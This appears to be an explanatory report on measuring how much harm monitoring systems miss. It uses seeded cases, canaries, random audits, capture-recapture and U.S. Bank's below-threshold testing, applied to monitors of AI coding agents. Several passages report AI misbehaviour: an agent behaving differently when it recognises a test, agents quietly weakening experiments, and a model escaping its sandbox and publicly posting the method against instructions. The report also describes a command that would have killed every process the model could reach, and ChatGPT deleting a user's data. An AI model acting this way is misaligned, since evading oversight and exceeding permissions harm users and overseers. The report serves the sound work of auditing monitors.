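Single seeds scattered through the work can do as well as bursts. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. They then added 50 displays with feedback. Some students got these spread throughout the task, all containing a T, while the others got them in a single burst, half containing a T. Both arrangements improved detection of the other Ts, and false alarms stayed very rare. In a later experiment, seeds without feedback still helped people find the kind of target planted most often. Seeds with feedback also slightly improved detection of a kind planted less often. Seeds probably help by making people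 expect more targets, and feedback by making sure they notice the seeds they missed.

Chen and Howe compared planting known cases with an existing safeguard, having two people read every image. They had one person read each image and used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, which raised the share with targets from 4% to 44%. Readers found more of the real targets but also seemed to raise more false alarms. There was no convincing evidence that they could tell targets from non-targets better than two readers could, so Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. The study had only seven pairs of first readers, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

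The main obstacle to planting cases in an alert queue is the extra work. The scattered seeds in Becker and colleagues' first experiment raised the share of displays with targets from 10% to 25%. Reaching even 10% in the example's full queue would take about 1,100 seeds a month. A burst of 40 cases at an hour each would take a reviewer a full working week, and in image searches the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. Short practice cases might be a quicker substitute, but nobody seems to have tested them on alert reviewers.

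If a triage agent filters the flags first and reviewers see only the 108 it passes on, adding 50 seeds raises the share of harmful-looking items from 7.5% to 37% and costs $2,500 a month. These seeds could then both measure the reviewers and keep them alert. However, about six in seven of the harmful-looking cases would be tests, so reviewers might start to assume that a real one is a test.

### Covert tests at US checkpoints

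In 2015, undercover investigators got fake weapons or explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, according to an ABC News report cited in *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015). Security caught 4% of the attempts, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 12% if the attempts are treated as independent. Fortune (2017), also citing an ABC News source, reported a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80% in another round in 2017. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) confirms that the second round covered 20 airports and found human, technical and procedural failures, but the detection rates are classified.

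The low rates show that a security system can fail most tests designed by capable people. They don't mean that screeners find only 4% or 20% of the weapons that passengers carry, because the investigators were looking for weaknesses and many real passengers with a gun may have forgotten about it. The two rounds are also hard to compare without knowing whether the second used easier tests.

Even in a steady programme, the tests can get harder. TSA's *Covert Testing* explains that once officers consistently discover the testers' methods, the testers start again with harder ones. This is sensible if the aim is to find weaknesses, but detection rates could fall while the officers are improving. A company that also wants to track changes in detection could keep a separate set of seeds at a constant difficulty.

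GAO's audit provides the best evidence of what happens when tests aren't properly hidden. TSA had local airport staff and headquarters staff run the same test scenarios. GAO compared their results, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal 2018. At passenger checkpoints, the local teams recorded higher detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the gap was larger than TSA's limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit.

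GAO's airport visits suggest why. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. A screener at another said officers often recognised a test because the testing staff used the same bag every time. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched, but failed many of those run by headquarters. The local teams also bought some of their own materials, so their tests may have differed from headquarters' tests in difficulty as well as secrecy.

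Tests can also lose their secrecy all at once. Defense Daily reports on a message to staff on a TSA network describing what some undercover testers looked like and how they worked. An official tried to recall it within 14 minutes, but nobody told the inspector general that the tests had been compromised.

Finding out why a test failed is harder than counting failures. TSA's testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to take the procedure seriously. In most of the failures GAO observed, headquarters testers said they chose the same cause by default after ruling out the other two. An alert team would do better to record what the reviewer opened and wrote, and ask the reviewer about it soon afterwards.

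The weaknesses have persisted despite repeated testing. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again reported problems with staff, procedures and equipment. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that more recent tests raised concerns about a 2025 policy that lets passengers keep their shoes on. The inspector general also disputed the former homeland security secretary's claim that the department had carried out all of the resulting recommendations.

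### Staged attacks in security operations

Security teams run similar tests when they hire a "red team" to attack their network without telling the analysts. The attack enters as raw activity, so it tests everything from the monitor's coverage to the final decision. But a company may stage only a few such attacks a year. If analysts catch three out of three, their true recall could still be as low as 44%. A large number of alerts doesn't make this estimate more certain, because one attack can set off hundreds, as the database break-in at the supercomputing centre did.

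There is little research on planting cases in security queues. Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance* describes analysts developing a "no threat" bias when false alarms are common. It notes that analysts who receive alarms only for actual attacks may never see one, and that few studies outside airport screening have examined the bias in real workplaces. Sandia's own near-realistic experiments were difficult to build, and the second had shortcomings. The evidence for planting cases in a security queue therefore comes mostly from airports and laboratory searches.

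### Canaries

A canary is a decoy that legitimate activity has no reason to touch, such as a password for an account nobody uses or a file of invented customer records. The company plants the decoy and waits for someone else to supply the harmful activity. This makes a canary a kind of monitor, unlike a seed, which tests the people and systems that watch for harm.

Almost all of a canary's alerts are real because its false positive rate is so low. Suppose that 30% of the harmful transcripts in the example touch a canary, but only one in 10 million harmless ones does. The odds formula gives:

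odds that an alert is real = (1 / 1,000,000) × (0.3 / 0.0000001) = 3 to 1

On average, there would be 3 true alerts and 1 false alert a month. The monitor's precision is 1 in 1,100, even though it catches three times as many harmful transcripts.

The result depends heavily on how rarely harmless activity touches the canary. Backup software, search tools and curious employees can all touch it. AI agents may do so more often, because an agent looking for background information might open every file in a folder. If one harmless transcript in a million touched the canary, there would be 10 false alerts a month and precision would fall from 75% to 23%. The company should therefore place canaries where ordinary tasks don't lead, and record which automatic processes can reach them.

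A canary alert should also skip the normal queue and go straight to an investigator. If it waits among 10,000 ordinary flags, a tired reviewer may clear it like the rest. The company can test this routing by occasionally setting off the canary itself, which makes that alert a seed.

The absence of canary alerts is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, because people and agents can do harm without touching a canary. A launderer who uses only their own account will not touch a bank's decoy account. The insider at the supercomputing centre could mine cryptocurrency without opening a file of fake records. An agent that quietly weakens an experiment may work only on the files it was given. The 30% in the calculation is also a guess, and a company can't improve it by counting alerts, since those come only from the cases the canary caught.

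### Harms that nobody thought to plant

Seeds resemble the harms their makers imagined, and this is their greatest weakness. Suppose the triage agent passes on 90% of the seeds and 90% of the true cases that resemble them. If half of all true cases are of kinds that nobody planted, and the agent passes on 50% of those, its true recall is 70%. The company's end-to-end recall would then be 44%, not 57%. Planting more of the same seeds would narrow the interval around 90% without revealing the problem, because the interval allows for chance but not for unrepresentative seeds.

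Seeds that keep people alert have a similar limit. In an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, frequently showing people one tool helped them find a rarer tool, but frequently showing them a water bottle didn't help them find a rare gun. Becker and colleagues found no benefit for a target that never appeared among their planted ones. Eye tracking in another of their experiments showed why: people looked earlier at items that resembled the targets they had seen most often, but didn't inspect more of each display. A company that planted only minor rule-breaking, because those cases were easy to build, might direct its reviewers' attention away from sabotage.

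A different error arises when a reviewer catches a planted case by noticing that it is artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images into which software had inserted a threat. The screeners judged that 34% either had visual flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

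The average detection rate at that airport was 88%. If screeners had caught every unrealistic threat, they would have caught about 82% of the realistic ones, so flawed images alone would not have made the score very misleading. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose. The larger danger may be that screeners learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

A triage agent can also pick up on such signs, including invented company names and logs that are tidier than real ones. If the company trains the agent on old seeds, the agent may learn to detect these signs instead of the harm. The same doubt applies to AI companies' results on synthetic cases. An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently than it would on a real case, so a high score on obvious seeds is weak evidence of how well it does its ordinary work.

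### Making seeds more like real cases

One remedy is to replay real incidents with the names, dates and amounts changed. Evans and colleagues did something close to this with their inserted mammograms, which no radiologist reported recognising. But a company may have few incidents to replay, and reviewers may remember them. Somebody also noticed these incidents, so they are probably easier to catch than the average true case. Including cases that reviewers first cleared and later found to be harmful would reduce this bias but not remove it.

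It also helps to have several people write the seeds, because a former investigator, an engineer who builds agents and an outside tester will probably imagine different harms. The company should compare the catch rates for each author's seeds. If reviewers catch 95% of one author's seeds and 50% of another's, the overall catch rate depends mostly on how many each person wrote. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends that an airport's image library contain many items representative of what screeners have to find.

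The company can also test whether people can tell seeds from real cases. It might show 50 pairs, each with one seed and one real case, to investigators who don't normally work on the queue, and ask them to pick the seed. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers. A score well above that would show that the seeds are recognizable, but a score of 25 wouldn't prove that they are indistinguishable, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of correct answers would run from 37% to 63%. The test also requires real cases, which are scarce.

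Another check is to compare how often people detect seeds with how often they detect real threats. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, proposed this for airport X-rays, with the same screeners judging real and projected threat images. A large difference would suggest that the seeds are too easy or too hard, even if nobody can identify the cause.

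Planted harmless cases are easier to obtain. If the same people build them the same way they build the seeds, reviewers should escalate them no more often than other harmless flags. If reviewers escalate them more often, they are probably reacting to signs of a test. Buser and colleagues note that airports can do something similar with software that inserts images of whole bags, some without a threat, which also lets them measure false alarms.

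Even with these remedies, the planted cases will include only kinds of harm that their authors thought of or that appeared in past incidents. To find other kinds, someone has to review a random sample of what the system cleared or never flagged.

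## Sampling what was cleared or never flagged

When a triage agent and then people review the flags, the company in the transcript example catches 5.7 of its 10 harmful transcripts a month. The table shows where the other 4.3 are.

| Where the missed cases are | Transcripts | Missed cases | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that reviewers cleared | 100 | 2.4 | 1 in 40 |
| Flags that the triage agent cleared | 9,900 | 0.9 | 1 in 11,000 |
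| Transcripts that the monitor never flagged | 9,990,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 million |

More than half of the missed cases are among the 100 or so flags that a person read and closed. The company can look for missed cases in three ways. Having someone review cleared flags again tests the triage agent and the reviewers. Reviewing items that scored just below the monitor's threshold shows whether the threshold is too high. Only reviewing a random sample of everything the monitor didn't flag can reveal harm that the monitor scored very low.

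### Reviewing cleared flags again

A second review of the 100 flags that people cleared would cost about $5,000 a month. If the second reviewers recognised 70% of the cases that the first reviewers missed, they would find 1.7 more a month, at about $3,000 each, and end-to-end recall would rise from 57% to 74%. The 70% figure is probably optimistic, because a case that one reviewer missed is likely to be hard for the next one too. But even if they recognised only 20%, each extra case would cost about $10,000, far less than the $55,600 per true case of reading the whole queue.

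The flags that the triage agent cleared are a much worse place to look for missed cases. Reading a random 1,000 of them each month would cost $50,000, and the sample would contain a missed case about once every 11 months.

The second review should be blind, meaning that the reviewer doesn't know the earlier decisions. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, make this point about lawyers who check each other's document searches. They compare these checks to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until a panel of experts found that it could answer only when the questioner knew the answer. If the people assessing a sample know or can guess the earlier decisions, the resulting estimate can be wrong by any amount.

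A second reviewer who sees only cleared flags will soon work out that they were all cleared, even if the first reviewer's notes are hidden, so the company should mix in escalated flags and some seeded positives. It should also choose the sample after the first reviewers have finished, because people who know that someone will check a particular decision may take more care over it. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) describes a similar precaution in disease testing, where people are chosen for random testing only after voluntary testing has closed for the day, so that the random tests can't affect who volunteers.

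When two reviewers disagree, the second isn't necessarily right. According to Grossman and Cormack, a document search does well if it scores 65% recall and 65% precision against an independent expert's judgments, which is about what another expert would score. A third reviewer who, like the second, doesn't know the earlier decisions should therefore settle disputed flags before the company counts them as misses.

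### What a clean random sample proves

Suppose the company reads 10,000 unflagged transcripts at random and finds no harm. The rule of three gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance that a sample of n items contains no harmful ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

For 10,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.03%, which allows for about 3,000 missed cases among the 9.99 million transcripts the monitor didn't flag. After spending $500,000, the company still couldn't rule out that the monitor catches 9 harmful transcripts a month and misses about 3,000.

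Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no deaths or even no complications. The rule holds only if the people checking would have noticed the event. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, anyone reading a report of zero side effects should therefore ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the company's reviewers recognise only 70% of true cases, the limit rises from 3,000 to about 4,300.

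A random sample has to be very large before it is likely to include a harmful transcript that the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor catches 9 harmful transcripts a month and misses 10, so that its recall is 47% rather than the 90% its tests suggest. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have a 1% chance of including at least one of the 10, and a sample of 5% of all transcripts would have a 40% chance. For a 95% chance, the company would have to read about 26% of all transcripts, or 2.6 million a month, at a cost of $130 million.

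The triage agent could read that many for $260,000. But if it forwarded 1% of harmless transcripts to people, they would have another 26,000 to review, at a cost of $1.3 million. The agent might also overlook the same cases as the monitor.

Measuring recall takes even more reading than finding one missed case. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the required random sample grows as harmful items become rarer:

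sample size = recall × (1 − recall) / (base rate × standard error²)

To estimate a recall of 90% with a standard error of five percentage points, at a base rate of one in a million, the company would need to sample 36 million transcripts, or more than three months of traffic. Accuracy is much easier to measure because every item in the sample provides information about it, but a monitor with high accuracy can still have very low recall.

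### Reading more where scores are high

The company can find more missed cases with the same number of reviews by reading a larger share of the higher-scoring transcripts. Suppose again that the monitor misses 10 cases a month, and most of them score just below the threshold. The company divides the unflagged transcripts into three bands by score and reads 10,000 in total.

| Monitor's score | Transcripts | Missed cases | Number read | Each case found counts as |
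|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 6 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Middling | 990,000 | 3 | 4,000 | 248 |
| Low | 8,990,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 8,990 |

To estimate the total, the company divides each case it finds by the chance that the sample would include it. It reads half of the top band, so each case found there counts as two. This correction is called inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson method:

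estimated missed cases = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the cases found

The company would have a 98% chance of reading at least one missed case, compared with 1% for a simple random sample of the same size. On average, it would read three missed cases in the top band, which gives an estimate of six for that band.

The estimate for all bands is correct on average, but any single estimate can be badly wrong. About 99% of the time, the sample would include none of the four missed cases in the lower bands, and the company would overlook them. If the sample included the one in the low band, the estimate would rise by 8,990.

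Moving reviews to the top band also leaves more uncertainty about low scores. A simple random sample would have included about 9,000 transcripts from the low band, and if reviewers found no missed cases among them, the upper limit for the whole band would be about 3,000. With only 1,000 transcripts, the limit is 27,000. Reporting each band separately would be more honest than giving one total. A company that mainly wants to find and fix mistakes should put most of its reviews near the threshold, while one that worries about unfamiliar kinds of harm should review more transcripts with low scores.

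The chance of selection can rise smoothly with the score. The database method in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) makes the chance proportional to the square root of the score, so an item with a score of 0.81 is nine times as likely to be sampled as one with 0.01. It also gives every item a minimum chance. Without that minimum, the sample could entirely miss a group of harmful items that the model always scores low.

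Poor scores can make the weighted estimate less precise than one from a simple random sample, though it is still correct on average as long as every harmful item had some chance of selection. According to *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), many neural networks are badly calibrated, particularly for rare categories.

Marchant and Rubinstein go further by updating each item's chance of selection as reviewers label more items. They tested several sampling methods on a record-matching task with about 1,075 non-matches for every match. Simple random sampling and an older method based on score bands had mean squared errors at least ten times those of the methods that chose items by importance. On datasets with milder imbalance, simple random sampling did about as well as the others. The most imbalanced dataset had about 3,400 common items for each rare one, whereas the transcript example has a million,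 so it isn't clear how large the benefit would be there.

### Below-threshold testing at U.S. Bank

Banks use a simple version of this idea, called below-threshold testing. Investigators review a sample of items that fell just short of raising an alert. If many of them lead to suspicious activity reports (SARs), the threshold is too high.

U.S. Bank ran such tests from at least 2007. Its monitoring software raised a fixed number of alerts each month, which the bank cut from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009 even as it grew. It also capped alerts from the six most active of its 22 separate detection rules. The bank acknowledged in its own documents as early as 2005 that the limits depended on staffing, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. For much of the period, it had only 25 to 30 investigators.

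Most of the details come from a statement of facts that the bank's parent company agreed with the Justice Department. By October 2009, investigators had tested 47 items that were less than 10% outside the alert threshold, and 17 of them (36%) led to a SAR, although the internal memo on the result gave the rate as 26%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that the rates for four rules had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the overall average at 50%.

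In the 2017 industry survey, about 4% of ordinary alerts led to reports, so the items that U.S. Bank normally ignored were more than ten times as likely to lead to a report as a typical bank's alerts. A SAR shows only that investigators were suspicious, but the bank judged its other alerts by the same standard. A small below-threshold sample is enough to detect a problem this large. The 2009 sample had a 95% interval of about 24% to 50%, and even the bottom of that range was high enough to show that the threshold needed to change.

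Staff on the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts. In April 2012, it stopped the tests instead. The committee justified this in its minutes by saying that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who proposed this reason had admitted that it relied on a small sample in which fewer than half had done so. According to the agreed statement, the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the resources to address.

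The bank later reanalysed six months of transactions from before it fixed the gaps in its monitoring. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late SARs, covering transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late SARs to the suppressed alerts. Others came from gaps such as money transfers that the bank hadn't monitored.

About 9% of the alerts in this larger review led to SARs, compared with half of the items in the below-threshold tests. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the review also covered other gaps, but the rate probably also falls further from the threshold. A high rate just below the threshold is a good reason to lower the threshold, but it isn't a reliable guide to how much suspicious activity lies further down.

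The OCC (2018), the bank's main regulator, fined it $75 million. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. A team's own tests are harder to ignore if it decides in advance what result would make it lower the threshold and who would pay for the extra reviews.

### The bias from checking only flagged items

If a company investigates only what its monitor flags, it will find true and false positives but no misses. Its measured recall, the known true positives divided by all known harmful cases, will then be 100% however bad the monitor is. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when doctors are more likely to check the diagnosis of patients who tested positive.

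*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

The correction is the same reweighting as before. If the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. The scan therefore detected 67 of the 117 cancers, or 57%.

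This correction is unstable when few misses turn up. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. It would be 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also cite a study of a human papillomavirus test that reported a corrected recall of 100%. One missed case among the patients doctors checked would have lowered that to about 70%.

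The instability is far worse in the transcript example. Suppose reviewers recognise all 9 true flags, and the company also reads 10,000 unflagged transcripts at random. If none are harmful, the corrected recall is 100%. If one is harmful, it counts as 999, and the corrected recall is 0.9%. Neither figure is useful without its margin of error.

A related problem arises when a company checks every item but checks some less thoroughly, for example by giving escalated flags a full investigation and cleared ones a quick look. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look better at both detecting disease and ruling it out. The company should investigate the cleared flags in its sample as thoroughly as the escalated ones, even though this costs more.

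### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers face a similar problem when they have to hand over all the documents relevant to a lawsuit. They often use software to rank a large collection and stop reading when they seem to have found most of the relevant documents. Elusion is the share of unread documents that are relevant, and an elusion test estimates it from a random sample of them.

Recall can be poor even when elusion is low. Suppose lawyers have found 10,000 relevant documents and left a million unread. If elusion is 1%, they have missed another 10,000 relevant documents, so recall is only 50%.

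According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), early practice in the field led to "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Two percentage points of a million unread documents is 20,000. Grossman and Cormack say people wrongly apply this margin of error to recall, where the true margin is several times larger. They say such a sample can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

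They also object to testing only the ranking software, because the keyword searches before it and the human reviewers after it miss relevant documents too. An elusion test therefore has to sample the documents discarded at every stage.

Another common mistake is to repeat the test until the review passes. Under a rule called "accept on zero", lawyers stop if a sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise they use the sample to retrain the software, continue the review and test again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that this is biased because the review is more likely to stop when chance has produced an unusually clean sample. For example, if an inadequate review has a 20% chance of passing each test and doesn't improve between tests, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five.

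An alert team that samples every month and stops after the first clean result would have the same problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related problem by calculating an upper limit on the chance that an AI system's next session will contain a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The limit stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop as soon as it is low enough.

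The Good–Turing estimate is the classic way to estimate the chance of seeing a new kind of failure. It uses the share of observations that are so far the only one of their kind. If 5 of 10,000 test sessions each contained a kind of failure seen in no other session, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session would be 0.05%. Good–Turing is designed for a single look at a fixed-size sample, so Li and colleagues developed a different estimate using statistical methods made for repeated looks. On data from real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a simple Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated looks.

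This is useful for kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant, but rarity is still a problem. If the list of known kinds stayed fixed, a 0.05% chance per session of a new kind of failure would mean 5,000 such failures in 10 million transcripts, counting repeats. The basic method also assumes that testers recognise every failure. An extension lets a cheap AI judge do some of the labelling, but still needs correct labels for some sessions.

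### Estimating the total from two detectors

A company can also estimate how many cases it has missed by comparing the cases found by two separate searches. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later check how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose a monitor finds 20 harmful transcripts, employees' complaints reveal 15, and 10 appear in both groups. The complaints revealed 10 of the monitor's 20, so if the two are independent, complaints reveal about half of all cases. The 15 they revealed are then about half of the total:

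total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The company knows of 25 different cases, and there are probably about five more that both detectors missed. Chapman's version of the formula, which is less biased in small samples, gives a total of 29.5. The method used in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study that compares two sources of case reports, gives a confidence interval of about 23 to 36. The lower end is impossible because the company already knows of 25 cases, which this simple interval doesn't take into account.

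The estimate is too low if the detectors tend to miss the same harmful transcripts. Suppose there are 60 harmful transcripts, and 30 of them are of a kind that neither detector can recognise. Among the other 30, the monitor could still find 20 and the second detector 15, with 10 found by both, so the estimate would still be 30. The monitor's recall would appear to be 67% when it was really 33%, and the error could not be detected from the three counts.

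The estimate will be too low if the cases one detector finds are also easier for the other to find, even if their blind spots aren't identical. It can be too high if the detectors specialise, for instance if one is good at payments and the other at code, because they will then have few cases in common.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of medical records research, notes that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis in one database are often responsible for reporting it to the others. Because of this dependence, the same cases tend to appear in more than one database, and the estimated total is probably too low. The reviewers recommend using at least three sources, which makes it possible to check whether two of them overlap more than they should. But a third source can't reveal cases that all three miss, so using three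 AI monitors built on the same model might add very little.

The method suits pairs of blind reviewers. In the example, 97 true flags reach reviewers in a year. If two reviewers independently recognise 70% each, each will find 68 and they will have about 48 in common, which gives an estimate of 96. But suppose 19 of the 97 are too subtle for either reviewer to recognise, and the two are independent on the rest. Each might still find 68, but they would have 59 in common, and the estimate would be only 78.

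One way to make the detectors independent is to use a random sample as the second one. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, applied this design to breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta. They combined routine hospital reports with a careful review of 200 randomly chosen patients' records. The routine reports could be as unrepresentative as they liked, because the researchers controlled how they chose the sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

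total = cases the first detector found + (cases only the sample found / share of the population sampled)

This works when cases are common enough to turn up in the sample. A sample of unflagged transcripts would usually contain none, so the estimated total would be the number the monitor had found. The design works much better for flags that reviewers cleared, because about one in 40 of those is harmful.

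### Users' reactions as a second detector

OpenAI has used people's reactions to find misbehaviour it hadn't anticipated in its tests. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then assessed whether ChatGPT's behaviour might have caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

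In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear how much to remove. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all of their data. The judge would have found this hard to detect if the user hadn't come back to complain. In other conversations, the judges identified problems that users didn't seem to have noticed.

If a tenth of conversations show a worsening mood and violations are twice as common there as elsewhere, that tenth contains only 18% of all violations. It is therefore better to sample those conversations more heavily but keep sampling the rest. More capable judges did better in OpenAI's tests, though OpenAI deliberately made problems more common in those tests than in live use.

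Users' reactions probably miss different cases from a monitor that looks for known kinds of rule-breaking, as capture-recapture requires. But users who get the harmful help they wanted have no reason to be upset. In one conversation, ChatGPT helped write what may have been a romance scam asking for a gift card. The judge caught it only because the user's draft messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". Agents that work for hours without a user produce even fewer reactions. A colleague may complain about a deleted folder, but an agent that quietly weakens an experiment may not upset anyone.

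## Judging a monitoring programme by its reported figures

A company can test its monitoring by planting cases in its own queue and sampling what its system cleared. Outsiders such as regulators, investors and customers mostly have to rely on the figures the company chooses to publish. These are usually the number of items scanned and the number of serious alerts, neither of which measures how much harm the system misses.

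### Six questions, in order

The order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later figures almost irrelevant.

1. **How much of the activity does the monitor cover?** The company should give a share for each kind of use and list any use it left out of the total.
2. **Was the monitor running the whole time?** The best evidence is a count of the items that went in and the items that got a score, for each route into the system.
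3. **What share of test cases reaches a person?** The share that the monitor flags is not enough, because later filters can drop a flag.
4. **What share of those cases does that person escalate?**
5. **How long does it take to respond?** The clock should start at the harmful act, not when the monitor begins its review.
6. **What did audits of cleared and unflagged items find?** The answer needs the size of the sample and how the company chose it.

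The company in the transcript example could truthfully report that its monitor catches 90% of harmful transcripts, but its end-to-end recall is 57% because the triage agent and the reviewers miss cases too. If the monitor also covered only 80% of activity and was off for one month in twelve, the 90% figure would still be correct, but the company would catch about 42% of all harm, assuming harm is spread evenly.

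### Why "no serious alerts" fits both safety and blindness

The table gives the chance that a company reports a year with no serious alerts, ignoring false alarms and assuming that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each case. Here, recall means the share of all serious cases that raise a serious alert, including cases in activity that the monitor doesn't cover.

| Recall | No serious cases | 3 serious cases | 10 serious cases |
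|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| 0% (monitor off) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If recall is 90%, a year with no detected cases is strong evidence of safety, because it lowers the odds that there were three serious cases rather than none by a factor of 1,000. At 10% recall, it lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.4.

Doubt about whether the monitor was running weakens the evidence further. If there is a 10% chance that the monitor with 90% recall was off all year, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 10. Even perfect recall wouldn't raise it above 10, because nearly all of the remaining doubt is about whether the monitor ran. A company with a well-tested monitor may therefore learn more by verifying that the monitor was on than by testing it again.

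The result also depends on what the company calls serious. A company that reserves its top severity level for proven sabotage will report fewer serious alerts than one that also uses it for any attempt to get around a restriction, even if their agents behave identically.

### OpenAI's March 2026 account

OpenAI published an early description of its internal monitoring in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system had covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. None of the real conversations triggered an alert at the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

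A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read properly. If the total was 30 million sessions, the system raised one moderate alert per 30,000. That could mean that the monitor is precise, that the agents mostly behave well or that the threshold is high, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. The staff tests are a kind of planted case, so they could have been used to estimate recall, but IT Brief UK doesn't report how many of them failed to raise an alert.

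OpenAI's one piece of evidence about recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This resembles a capture-recapture estimate, with employees as the second detector. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees reported five interactions, the monitor's recall on such cases could be as low as 57%, and if they reported 50, as low as 93%. GovAI makes the more basic objection that the comparison is uninformative if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

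Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitoring system, mainly in custom or local setups. Out of 30 million sessions, that would be up to 30,000, and they are not a random sample. An engineer with an unusual setup may also be doing unusual work with unusual permissions. More importantly, the percentage covers only coding agents in internal use, so it doesn't show that OpenAI monitored 99.9% of everything its models did.

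IT Brief UK reports that the system reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. That figure is a reasonable measure of how soon the monitor sees a harmful act if the session is short, but not if an agent works for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. It then posted its results to a public GitHub page, against its instructions. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several outsiders had already seen the method and went on to use it. A review that started after the session ended would have come too late to prevent this.

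OpenAI paused internal use of that model and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can interrupt it. To test the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Without counts, an outsider can't tell whether "considerably more" means a rise from 2 to 5 out of 10 or from 40 to 90 out of 100. The result also depends on OpenAI's severity judgements. One case it rated as low severity was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if it hadn't timed out.

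### OpenAI's October 2026 account

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) answers more of the six questions. The system now has four automated layers, in this order: probes on the agent's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what remains.

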